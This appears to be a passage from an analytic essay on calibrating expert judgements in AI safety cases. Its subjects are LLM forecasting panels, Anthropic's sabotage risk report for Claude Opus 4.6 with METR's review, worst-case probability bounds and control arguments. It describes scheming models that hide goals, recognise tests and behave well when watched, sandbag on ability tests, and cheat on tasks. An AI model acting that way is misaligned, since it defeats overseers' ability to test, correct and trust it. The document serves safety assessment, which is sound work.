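Barrett and colleagues gave each copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each copy stated a probability, saw a summary of the group's answers and then gave a new probability. This continued for five rounds, or until the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted most heavily towards the copies whose answers changed least between rounds. This method rewards consistency, which does not guarantee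 accuracy. Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds less than his foxes did and were worse forecasters.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters, and better calibrated on these questions. That is a respectable result for a small model, especially since the human forecasters could use more recent news. But a forecaster who avoids extremes can be calibrated while knowing little, as Ada was when she said 50% every time.

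Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave the eighth, "Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning", 19% ± 5%.

The 5% in "19% ± 5%" is the standard deviation of the answers when Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times. It shows how much GPT-4o-mini's answer varies from one run to the next, and doesn't mean that the true probability probably lies between 14% and 24%. If doubts like this one proved justified 60% of the time, the panel would still answer 19% ± 5%. More runs would give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, and lowering the setting that controls the randomness of its output would make the runs agree more closely, but neither would make the answer more accurate.

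Agreement among the experts may still carry some information. On the Metaculus questions, the panel was right more often when its members agreed, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). But all 50 experts are copies of one model, so they share its errors.

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to the confidence of a weather forecaster who is 95% sure of sunshine because her past forecasts of sunshine were wrong one time in 20. Nobody could obtain the 19% by counting outcomes this way, because there is no set of comparable safety cases for which people later found out whether the model had been scheming.

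Their calculations for a small part of the cyber safety case also show how accurate such numbers would have to be. This part has seven components, all of which must hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needs about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Suppose an expert gives all seven components 99.3%, but only 98% of the claims she rates this highly are true. Confidence in the whole should then be 87%, so the chance that the argument fails is 13% instead of 5%. Even with no errors, she would need a record of more than 400 independent claims to support her 99.3%. If a 19% doubt about one component remained unresolved, confidence in the whole could not exceed 81%.

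These figures assume every component is necessary. Barrett and colleagues note that a case with several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They found it hard to produce credible numbers, but think trying to improves a safety case by revealing which doubts matter most. A developer can benefit from such a ranking of doubts without believing the probabilities.

### What *Scalable Delphi* validated

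Lorenz and Fritz recognise that nobody can check the quantities that matter most. They therefore ask whether their panel passes tests that any reliable judge should pass, including estimating similar quantities whose values are known.

The known values were the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. BountyBench measures how well 10 agents detect, exploit and repair security flaws. Cybench tests 16 agents on puzzles from security competitions, and CyberGym tests 12 agents on reproducing known software flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one success rate at a time and had the panel estimate it from the others. The correlation between estimated and actual rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

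Lorenz and Fritz call this strong calibration, but a correlation can't show that, since it would be 1 even if every estimate from the panel were double the correct figure. Their own definition also requires that the panel's stated ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. They list two kinds of correlation and the average error as measures, none of which tests the ranges.

The high correlations are also less impressive than they look. On BountyBench, agents repaired flaws far more often than they detected them, so predicting the average for each task type gave a correlation of 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, the panel received descriptions of the agents that partly revealed the answers. One described Claude 4.5 Sonnet as "achieving the highest reported unguided Cybench success", and another reported an agent's "near-zero performance" on the kind of task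 in CyberGym. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the panel more information, the agent descriptions accounted for most of the improvement on Cybench. They take this as a sign that the panel reasons from evidence, but some of that evidence came close to stating the result.

Their comparison with human experts used a question with no known answer. Two human panels had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1 and differed from the first panel by 12.8 points. At least one of the panels was badly wrong, and nobody knows which, so GPT-5.1's agreement with one of them is little evidence of its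 accuracy.

In another test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five cybersecurity specialist roles with five identical superforecaster roles. The average estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the procedure matters more than the roles. The small changes could also mean that five roles played by one model provide little more than one opinion.

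Estimating an agent's success rate at hacking is very different from estimating whether a system has a harmful goal. The agents were trying to succeed, anyone could count the successes, and the panel could compare each agent with others on the same tasks. A system with a hidden goal may be trying to look harmless, and there is no list of similar systems with known goals to compare it with. Lorenz and Fritz advise testing whether their results hold for other kinds of risk before anyone uses the method there. They also don't propose replacing human experts where the stakes are high.

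### The survey of 272 experts

MIT's survey used human experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

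The panel did not rank AI systems pursuing unintended goals among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and false information. But it still put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24 risks, including unintended goals, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions.

A safety case can't use this figure as the probability that a system has a harmful goal. One expert might think harmful goals have a 50% chance of arising and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. Another might think they have a 5% chance of arising and would certainly cause a catastrophe if they did. Both would answer 5%, although they disagree by a factor of ten about how likely harmful goals are to arise. The survey also covers AI in general rather than the specific system and setting that a safety case addresses.

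MIT's summary describes the experts by their professions and institutions and mentions no seed questions. The panel's size doesn't make up for this, because it can't remove an error that most of the experts share.

Part of the survey may eventually give the experts a track record. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the experts should expect at least 1.8 of them to do so. If none did, that would be only modest evidence against the panel, because it would happen about 15% of the time if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. The risks probably share causes, which would make it even more likely that none causes a catastrophe. People may also disagree about whether a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms has occurred.

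### Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic calls the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also considers it very unlikely that the model consistently pursues a dangerous goal. It gives no numerical probability for either.

The judgement about goals combines three claims. According to Anthropic, its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a dangerous goal, its tests found no evidence of one in Opus 4.6, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these sufficient alone.

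The claim about training depends partly on another AI system's judgement. Anthropic's researchers believed that their training tasks were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but they had no satisfactory definition of "narrow". They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each task from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking, and no task it managed to rate scored above 18. Nobody knows how often a task with a score of 18 produces a dangerous goal. METR recommends that Anthropic use several different language models, have people verify the results, and test the rating process by trying to defeat it.

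Anthropic has better evidence about its audits, because it tested them on models with planted dispositions. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 odd behaviours without human help. In another, the same kind of audit rated four deliberately misaligned models as less aligned than normal versions. In a third, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones.

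Exercises like these are the closest thing in the report to a scored record, but they measure how well the audits work, not how accurate the people who wrote "very low" are. They are also small. Even if the four misaligned models and the three saboteurs were independent tests, seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a method that misses up to 35% of such models. All the models were weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that only one of its major exercises involved extensive work to make the disposition hard to discover, and that exercise used Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model.

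Anthropic also relies on Opus 4.6 having limited abilities, since a less capable model would find it harder to hide a goal or carry out a complicated plan. Its main evidence about the model's ability to do AI research is a survey of 16 employees. None believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The case for low risk depends on the model's goals as well as its abilities, but the survey didn't cover its goals.

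METR points out that "0 of 16" somewhat overstates the result. Three participants had originally said that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but being singled out for a follow-up may also have pressured them. A developer could avoid this doubt by publishing the original answers next to the revised ones.

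A yes-or-no survey also leaves out the probabilities needed to test calibration. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance, the result would still be 0 of 16. They did give numbers when they estimated how much Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of this spread may reflect different kinds of work, but it still shows how much people at one company can disagree about a model they use, even on a question unrelated to hidden goals.

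Anthropic had promised these reports for models more capable than Opus 4.5 to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The report adds much other evidence but still uses such assessments.

### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It answered "Uncertain" on the separate claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial tests, and that Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough how this changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misconduct that the alignment assessment had missed. None of it was severe, but it suggested there might be more.

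METR could doubt this claim and still accept the overall rating, because the rating also depends on the model's limited abilities and on Anthropic's safeguards. Suppose a model with a dangerous goal would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.01% if the chance of such a goal is 1%, and 0.2% if it is 20%. Many people would call both figures very low, so two reviewers could agree on the rating even if their estimates of the chance of a dangerous goal differed by a factor of 20.

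For some kinds of sabotage, the judgement about goals matters more. Anthropic considers eight ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe and rates how much the model's lack of any inclination towards sabotage reduces each risk. It rates this factor "strong" for three of them: doing deliberately poor safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. It rates its monitoring as weak for the first and third. METR considers the arguments about these same three risks weakened by their reliance on the alignment assessment, which provides the evidence about the model's goals.

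METR also objects that Anthropic never says how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal. Without a threshold, people can explain away each new failure. Anthropic attributes the failures it found mostly to the model trying too hard to finish its tasks, which may well be correct. But in its tests of how long a task each model can complete, METR found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5 (it warns that it didn't check the two models the same way). If Anthropic had said in advance what rate of cheating would change its mind, readers could judge whether these results reach that rate.

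Anthropic's argument from experience depends on whether evidence about one model transfers to the next. The company thinks Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the absence of warning signs during Opus 4.5's wide use is reassuring. METR saw confidential details of how the training had changed and concluded that the difference was too large for strong reassurance. It wanted evidence from earlier experiments that changes of this size do not damage a model's alignment.

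METR also says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence against a reckless schemer, but much weaker evidence against a patient one. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could hide a goal for months because it can't risk getting caught, but considers this very unlikely without earlier failures that would have given a warning.

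A second reviewer is most useful when it has different information, and METR had some, including results from its own tests. But much of the evidence was Anthropic's, so gaps in that evidence could have misled both. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, an arrangement that METR disclosed and hopes to end. METR still published plenty of criticism, and says the only redactions were to one minor point about training. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In its review of the revised version, METR (2026) reached the same overall conclusion. The exchange improved the argument, but it didn't show how accurate either party's judgement was, because nobody learned whether the model had a hidden goal.

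### Paper safety and false precision

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, object to how AI researchers have adopted safety cases from other industries, where engineers maintain a case throughout a system's life. They say that AI safety cases tend to argue that a system is safe to deploy because the developer couldn't find a problem with it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They warn that without this longer process, a safety case may become "paper safety", a formality that approves what the developer already wants to do.

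This criticism applies only partly to Anthropic, which does use its training decisions as evidence. For example, it says it avoided very long tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR objected that this part of the argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, although dangerous goals might also arise from pretraining text or fine-tuning examples.

Following aerospace practice more closely would not remove the need for judgement either. Aircraft engineers know from many past failures which designs are dangerous. AI developers have no comparable record of which training methods produce hidden goals, so their assurance that they trained a system carefully is still largely expert opinion. The York criticism is strongest on timing, because experts who give an opinion only at deployment have little chance to learn that their earlier opinions were wrong.

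The best defence of the developers is that someone has to make these judgements and that it is more honest to express them in words than in numbers. Anthropic says that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment and must therefore weigh many kinds of evidence. If it had written "0.3%", readers might have thought that someone had measured the risk. Barrett and colleagues also report that Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method for assessing confidence they used, think that reliable absolute probabilities will often be unattainable.

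The reply is a good argument against giving a precise figure, but a wide range would also avoid false precision, and it would give readers more information. In 2025, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". It used almost the same wording for Opus 4.6, a more capable model. The risk may have stayed the same because better safeguards offset the model's greater abilities, or it may have risen tenfold and still be very low. If a later report called the risk "low", readers would know that Anthropic thought it had increased, but not by how much. These ratings also can't be scored for calibration, because they state no probability.

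## What a safety case may assume when calibration cannot be shown

Nobody has shown that experts are calibrated about the goals of AI systems, but a developer writing a safety case still has to decide whether to average the experts' opinions, correct them, add a margin for error, or leave them out of the calculation. The options below are ordered from most trusting to strictest.

Suppose five experts examine a model and put the chance that it has a hidden harmful goal at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%.

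### Equal weights and the full spread

The least strict option is to accept the experts' probabilities without adjustment and weight every expert equally. Equal weights were at least as well calibrated as performance weights in the elicitation studies, so a developer without relevant seed questions has little reason to use other weights.

Counting everyone equally still doesn't give a single figure. The mean of the five answers is 7.7%, the geometric mean is 2.7% and the median is 2%. A developer that accepts at most a 5% chance could release the model if it used the median but not if it used the mean. Without the fifth expert's answer, the mean would have been 2.1%.

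The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to have given the correct probability. The median would still be 2% if the fifth expert had said 90%, so reporting only the median can hide the opinion that a safety case most needs to address. Publishing all five figures with the reasons for them is better.

A single expert's best guess can also understate the risk. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge how often a nuclear safety function would fail when needed. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The main group was about 90% confident that the function would fail less than once in 100 demands, yet their answers implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100. Their uncertainty was lopsided, since a failure rate can be much higher than expected but can't fall below zero. In a worked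 example with the same feature, the most likely rate is 0.3% and the average is 1%. If an expert says "probably 0.3%, but it could be a lot worse", the average implied by her beliefs may therefore be higher than 0.3%, and the developer should ask for her whole range.

The spread measures how much the experts disagree, not how accurate they are. If the same evidence misled all five, the true figure could be well above 30%. Equal weighting is a fair way to report a panel's opinion, but anyone who relies on the resulting number still assumes that the panel is roughly calibrated.

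### Corrections from scored questions

A developer could instead correct the experts' probabilities using their errors on the most similar questions with known answers, which at present would be questions about models with planted goals. Suppose researchers plant harmful goals in half of a set of practice models, and the panel estimates the probability that each model has one. If 10% of the models given a probability of 2% turn out to have a harmful goal, the obvious correction is to read the panel's 2% as 10%.

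That 10% depends on how common harmful goals were in the practice set. What the record really shows is that the panel says "2%" nine times as often about a harmless model as about a harmful one. If the panel reacts to real models in the same way, Bayes' rule gives a different correction for each rate of harmful goals:

| Share of models with harmful goals | Corrected probability when the panel says 2% |
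|---|---|
| 50%, as in the practice set | 10% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to real models. Every row also assumes that the panel can detect a real harmful goal as easily as a planted one. If a model hides its goal so well that the panel can't tell it from a harmless model, the panel's answer carries no information, and the corrected probability is the share in the left-hand column. The correction therefore depends, as the original 2% did, on results from planted goals carrying over to real ones, though it assumes this of the experts' error rates rather than their calibration.

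Safety engineers sometimes use a rule of thumb to discount claims that rest mainly on expert judgement. Their standards sort systems into safety integrity levels, each of which covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that assessors should discount such a claim heavily, for example by two levels, and perhaps limit how strong it can be. A two-level discount multiplies the claimed probability of failure by 100, so 0.01% becomes 1%. Bloomfield and colleagues didn't derive this factor from scored errors. It would also turn the panel's median of 2% into 200%, so it makes sense only for very small probabilities.

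Corrections to the panel's estimates are easier to defend if the developer only raises them. If the panel understates the danger from planted goals, the developer should raise its estimates for real models, because concealed goals are probably harder to find than planted ones. The developer shouldn't lower the estimates if the panel overstates the danger from planted goals, because the panel could still understate the danger from a model that conceals its goal.

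### Adding the doubt to the risk

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a bound for an expert who can say only one thing about her uncertainty, such as "I am 90% confident that the risk is no more than 1%." They ask what the worst set of beliefs consistent with this statement would be. In the worst case, the risk is exactly 1% if she is right, and harm is certain if she is wrong. With x for the claimed risk and y for the doubt about the claim:

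worst-case risk = x × (1 − y) + 1 × y = x + y − xy

A 1% risk held with 10% doubt gives 10.9%. Other combinations show how much the doubt matters:

| Claimed risk | Doubt about the claim | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With 10% doubt, the expert gains almost nothing by lowering her claim from 1% to 0.1%, or even to zero. A 0.1% claim supports a limit of 1% only if the doubt is at most about 0.9%. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in a claim below that limit. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

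The bound covers the worst way the expert could be wrong, but it relies on her own estimate of how likely she is to be wrong, which also needs to be calibrated. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts made with complete certainty were wrong 16% of the time. If an expert were wrong as often when certain about an AI's goals, the worst-case risk would be 16% even when she claimed there was none. A developer can't fix this by choosing a chance of error that looks cautious, but it can publish the highest chance of error at which its decision would still stand and let readers judge whether the true chance is lower.

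#### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, arrive at almost the same formula by asking what a very low risk estimate means. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has given the chance only on the condition that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

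This is the bound of Bloomfield and colleagues if harm is certain whenever the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use a milder assumption in their example, in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They give the report's argument a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did occur, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had happened.

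For most arguments, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed is too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results.

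*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. An earlier safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, used about 30 steps of reasoning to put one danger below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Critics did find a gap in it after the collider had run for five years. When they filled the gap, their estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

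Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. In a safety case about AI goals, the theory might concern how training shapes goals, the model might concern how closely honeypots resemble real use, and the calculations would turn test results into probabilities. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate given that the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 20% chance of containing a flaw.

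Checking the calculations again would barely reduce that 20%. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory left out heating by radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The researchers who failed to predict emergent misalignment were in a similar position, since none of their theories pointed to it.

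A developer that finds the worst case too pessimistic can argue that harm would be unlikely even if the experts were wrong. For a 1% claim with 10% doubt, the result depends heavily on how unlikely:

| Chance of harm if the experts' argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% |

The developer then has to defend its choice of row with evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that one could assume a claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, but say this is harder to defend. With a limit of 1%, this assumption would raise the largest tolerable doubt about a 0.1% claim from 0.9% to about 9%.

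#### Why clean tests may not reduce the doubt

For ordinary software, testing can quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 90% confident that a program's probability of failure is at most 0.05% each time it is used. The worst-case probability is about 10% before any tests, 0.13% after 50 tests without a failure and 0.054% after 1,000. It falls so fast because a program certain to fail would have failed the first test.

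The calculation requires that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. A scheming model could violate both conditions. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, we would expect a perfect test record even from a model that is certain to cause harm in real use, so the worst case stays at about 10% however many tests it passes.

### Leaving the goal judgement out of the calculation

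The strictest option gives the experts' probability no numerical weight. The developer assumes that the model has a harmful goal and tries to show that the risk is acceptable anyway. It can use what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls an inability argument, that the model can't cause the harm, or a control argument, that safeguards would stop it. If the model lacks the skills and access needed to cause the harm, the inability argument holds regardless of the model's goals.

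In the formula from Balesni and colleagues, this means setting the probability that the model will scheme to 1. In their invented example, about 0.75% of a red team's attacks succeed, and nearly all the others get caught. Suppose every attempt has the same chances of succeeding and of getting caught, and the developer stops using the model the first time it catches an attack. A hostile model then has about a 0.75% chance of succeeding before it gets caught, however often it tries. A developer with a limit of 1% could meet it without relying on anyone's opinion about the model's goals.

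Inability arguments still require someone to judge whether the red team attacked as skilfully as the model could and whether the ability tests showed everything the model can do. A model with a harmful goal might do badly on those tests on purpose, so an inability argument can depend partly on the model's goals. But developers can check much of this, for example by comparing the red team with the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The bigger limitation is that inability arguments stop holding as models become more capable.

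Experts still have the important job of finding objections under this option. An objection can be useful even if the person who raises it is badly calibrated, because other people can check it. The expert who said 30% may be much too pessimistic, but if her reason is that the model recognises most of the tests, the developer can investigate whether it does.

Barrett and colleagues describe how to organise the search for weaknesses in a safety case. A team with varied backgrounds writes the case and attacks it in regular sessions, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues outside the team then look for weaknesses, followed by people outside the company. The team revises the case after each stage. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm if a prosecutor argues the opposite. In one of their examples, outside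 reviewers of a missile defence system found that the system might launch by accident.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as one of four ways to assess confidence, along with checking the logic, searching for objections and examining the remaining risks. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby would use numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems, whereas people tend to want a number most when the stakes are high.

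Experts on nuclear waste have also kept a judgement out of a risk calculation. In the 1990s, a committee of the US National Academies advised on safety standards for a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The committee wanted to combine the results of all the simulations into a single risk estimate, but it left out the possibility that people might one day break into the repository. The *EPA Yucca Executive Summary* records that the committee recommended against calculating that danger as a risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency later issued a rule with a separate standard for human intrusion (EPA 2015).

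The Yucca Mountain committee was less strict about where future people would live and how they would act. *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995) reports that the committee acknowledged science could not predict either, yet took a probabilistic approach to people's exposure. Yucca Mountain is therefore a precedent for handling one unpredictable danger separately, but it provides no general rule for deciding which judgements should be given a number.

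### How Britain licensed the software at Sizewell B

The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s is a closer precedent, because experts disagreed about a number on which a safety case depended. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reactor's main protection system used software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence.

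The engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant. The reactor also had a simpler hardware backup system, for which they could make a stronger claim. With this backup, the software only had to keep failures to 1 in 1,000 demands. Regulators accepted that figure based on how the engineers had produced the software and on extensive analysis of the program. After the reactor was licensed, tests that represented real operation supported the figure with high confidence.

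Even so, nobody had made clear how confident the assessors were in 1 in 1,000, how confident the regulators needed to be, or what to do about the remaining doubt. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as true. By the worst-case bound, this reasoning works only if they were at least 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000 or had test results to add.

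The engineers at Sizewell responded to disagreement by making the safety case depend less on the disputed judgement. AI developers can do the same by strengthening safeguards until a high probability of a harmful goal would be tolerable. But they can't count on the later confirmation that Sizewell's engineers got, because an AI model may recognise tests and behave differently, which the Sizewell software could not do. Sizewell also had a hardware backup that used different technology from the software, whereas an AI model and another AI model monitoring it may share weaknesses.

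### Several legs judged by the same experts

A developer may hope to make up for uncertain judgements by combining several lines of evidence. Suppose a model has a harmful goal, and the experts think that behavioural tests, a probe and a study of the training process would each miss it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time.

Suppose these experts are overconfident, and failures they give a 10% chance actually happen 30% of the time. All three methods then miss the goal together 2.7% of the time, which is 27 times the original 0.1%. The increase is this large because multiplying the three failure rates also multiplies the threefold error in each.

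Being unsure about the experts' calibration has a similar effect. If a reviewer thinks the true failure rate for each leg is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance that all three fail is the average of 0.1% and 2.7%, which is 1.4%. Using the average rate of 20% for each leg would give only 0.8%. If she learns that one leg has failed, she should trust the others less, because the failure is evidence that the experts are overconfident.

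These figures still assume that the model has to get past each method separately. If one way of hiding a goal defeats all three, the second and third legs of the argument add nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much a second leg can help. In their example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption and leaves 10% doubt even if its assumption is true, so one leg gives 81% confidence in the claim.

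| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

In the last row, the two assumptions are always false together, so the second leg adds no confidence. (The figures are cautious, because they assume two sound legs give no more confidence than one.) Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is rarely believable, since discovering that one assumption is false suggests that people don't understand the system well. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world overstated the accuracy of these measurements, despite checking one another's work.

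Having different experts judge each leg would reduce the effect of personal overconfidence, but not the effect of an error in a theory that the whole field shares. Choosing legs that still hold when others fail helps more. Ord and colleagues praise the later safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. Theory predicts that any tiny black holes would decay. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and those produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they lost their charge, the survival of very dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. In an AI safety case, a control argument can be such a leg, because it assumes that the argument about the model's goals has failed.

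### Objections to strict rules

On its own, the worst-case bound would prevent almost any deployment of a capable model, since no claim held with 5% doubt can bring the risk below 5%. Bishop and colleagues themselves call it too conservative to be useful without test evidence. Ord and colleagues consider a similar complaint, that if every argument might be flawed, nobody could safely drop a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This reply doesn't help AI developers, because people can describe plausible ways for a capable model to cause serious harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

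It is better to combine the bound with safeguards. Suppose experts put the chance of a harmful goal at 1%, with 10% doubt about that estimate, so that the worst case is 10.9%. If a model with such a goal has a 0.75% chance of causing harm, the overall risk is about 0.08%, provided that whatever misled the experts did not also mislead the red team. Without the experts, the developer would have to assume 0.75%. Their judgement therefore reduces the assumed risk about ninefold, which is useful but much less than the hundredfold reduction from taking the 1% at face value.

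Another objection is that decisions need some probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes this point by comparison with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but people have to work with them when doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but a developer can work backwards from the decision instead of choosing a number first. If it accepts at most a 0.1% chance of harm, and a model with a harmful goal has a 0.75% chance of causing harm, it can release the model as long as the chance of a harmful goal is below about 13%.

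A claim of "below 13%" is much easier to defend than one of "about 2%". Four of the five experts in the example agree with it, and the developer can concentrate on the evidence that leads the fifth to say 30%. If the fifth expert's view remains reasonable after the developer has examined that evidence, the panel can't settle the decision, and whoever approves the release should say that they are relying on the other four.

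For some purposes, the experts need good discrimination but not calibration. A developer choosing between two versions of a model, or deciding which to audit first, needs to know only which is more worrying. But a ranking can't show that even the safest version is safe enough. Nobody has demonstrated good discrimination on concealed goals either, and a panel might rank a model safest because it hides its goal best.

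Critics of the strictest option can fairly say that refusing to use numbers hides judgement instead of removing it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers make it easier to locate disagreements and learn from mistakes. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, people can find the error. A developer can get these benefits without relying on the numbers by recording each expert's probability, giving it no credit in the calculation, and scoring any predictions that later become checkable.

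The hardest objection is that companies may be unable to produce strong safety cases for very capable models in the few years they expect to have, and competition may push them to release the models anyway. Suppose the best available evidence leaves a 4% chance that a model is scheming, and the company accepts at most a 0.2% chance of serious harm. It would need good evidence that its safeguards stop a scheming model at least 95% of the time. Without that evidence, it may decide that pausing would only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

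That may justify releasing a model without a successful safety case, but it doesn't justify calling the case successful. If the company goes ahead, it should publish the risk it is accepting and explain why it thinks pausing would be worse. Lowering the stated doubt until the case passes would deny regulators and the public the information they need to disagree.

### A specimen record of an expert judgement

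A safety case could record the opinions of the five experts as follows. The details are invented.

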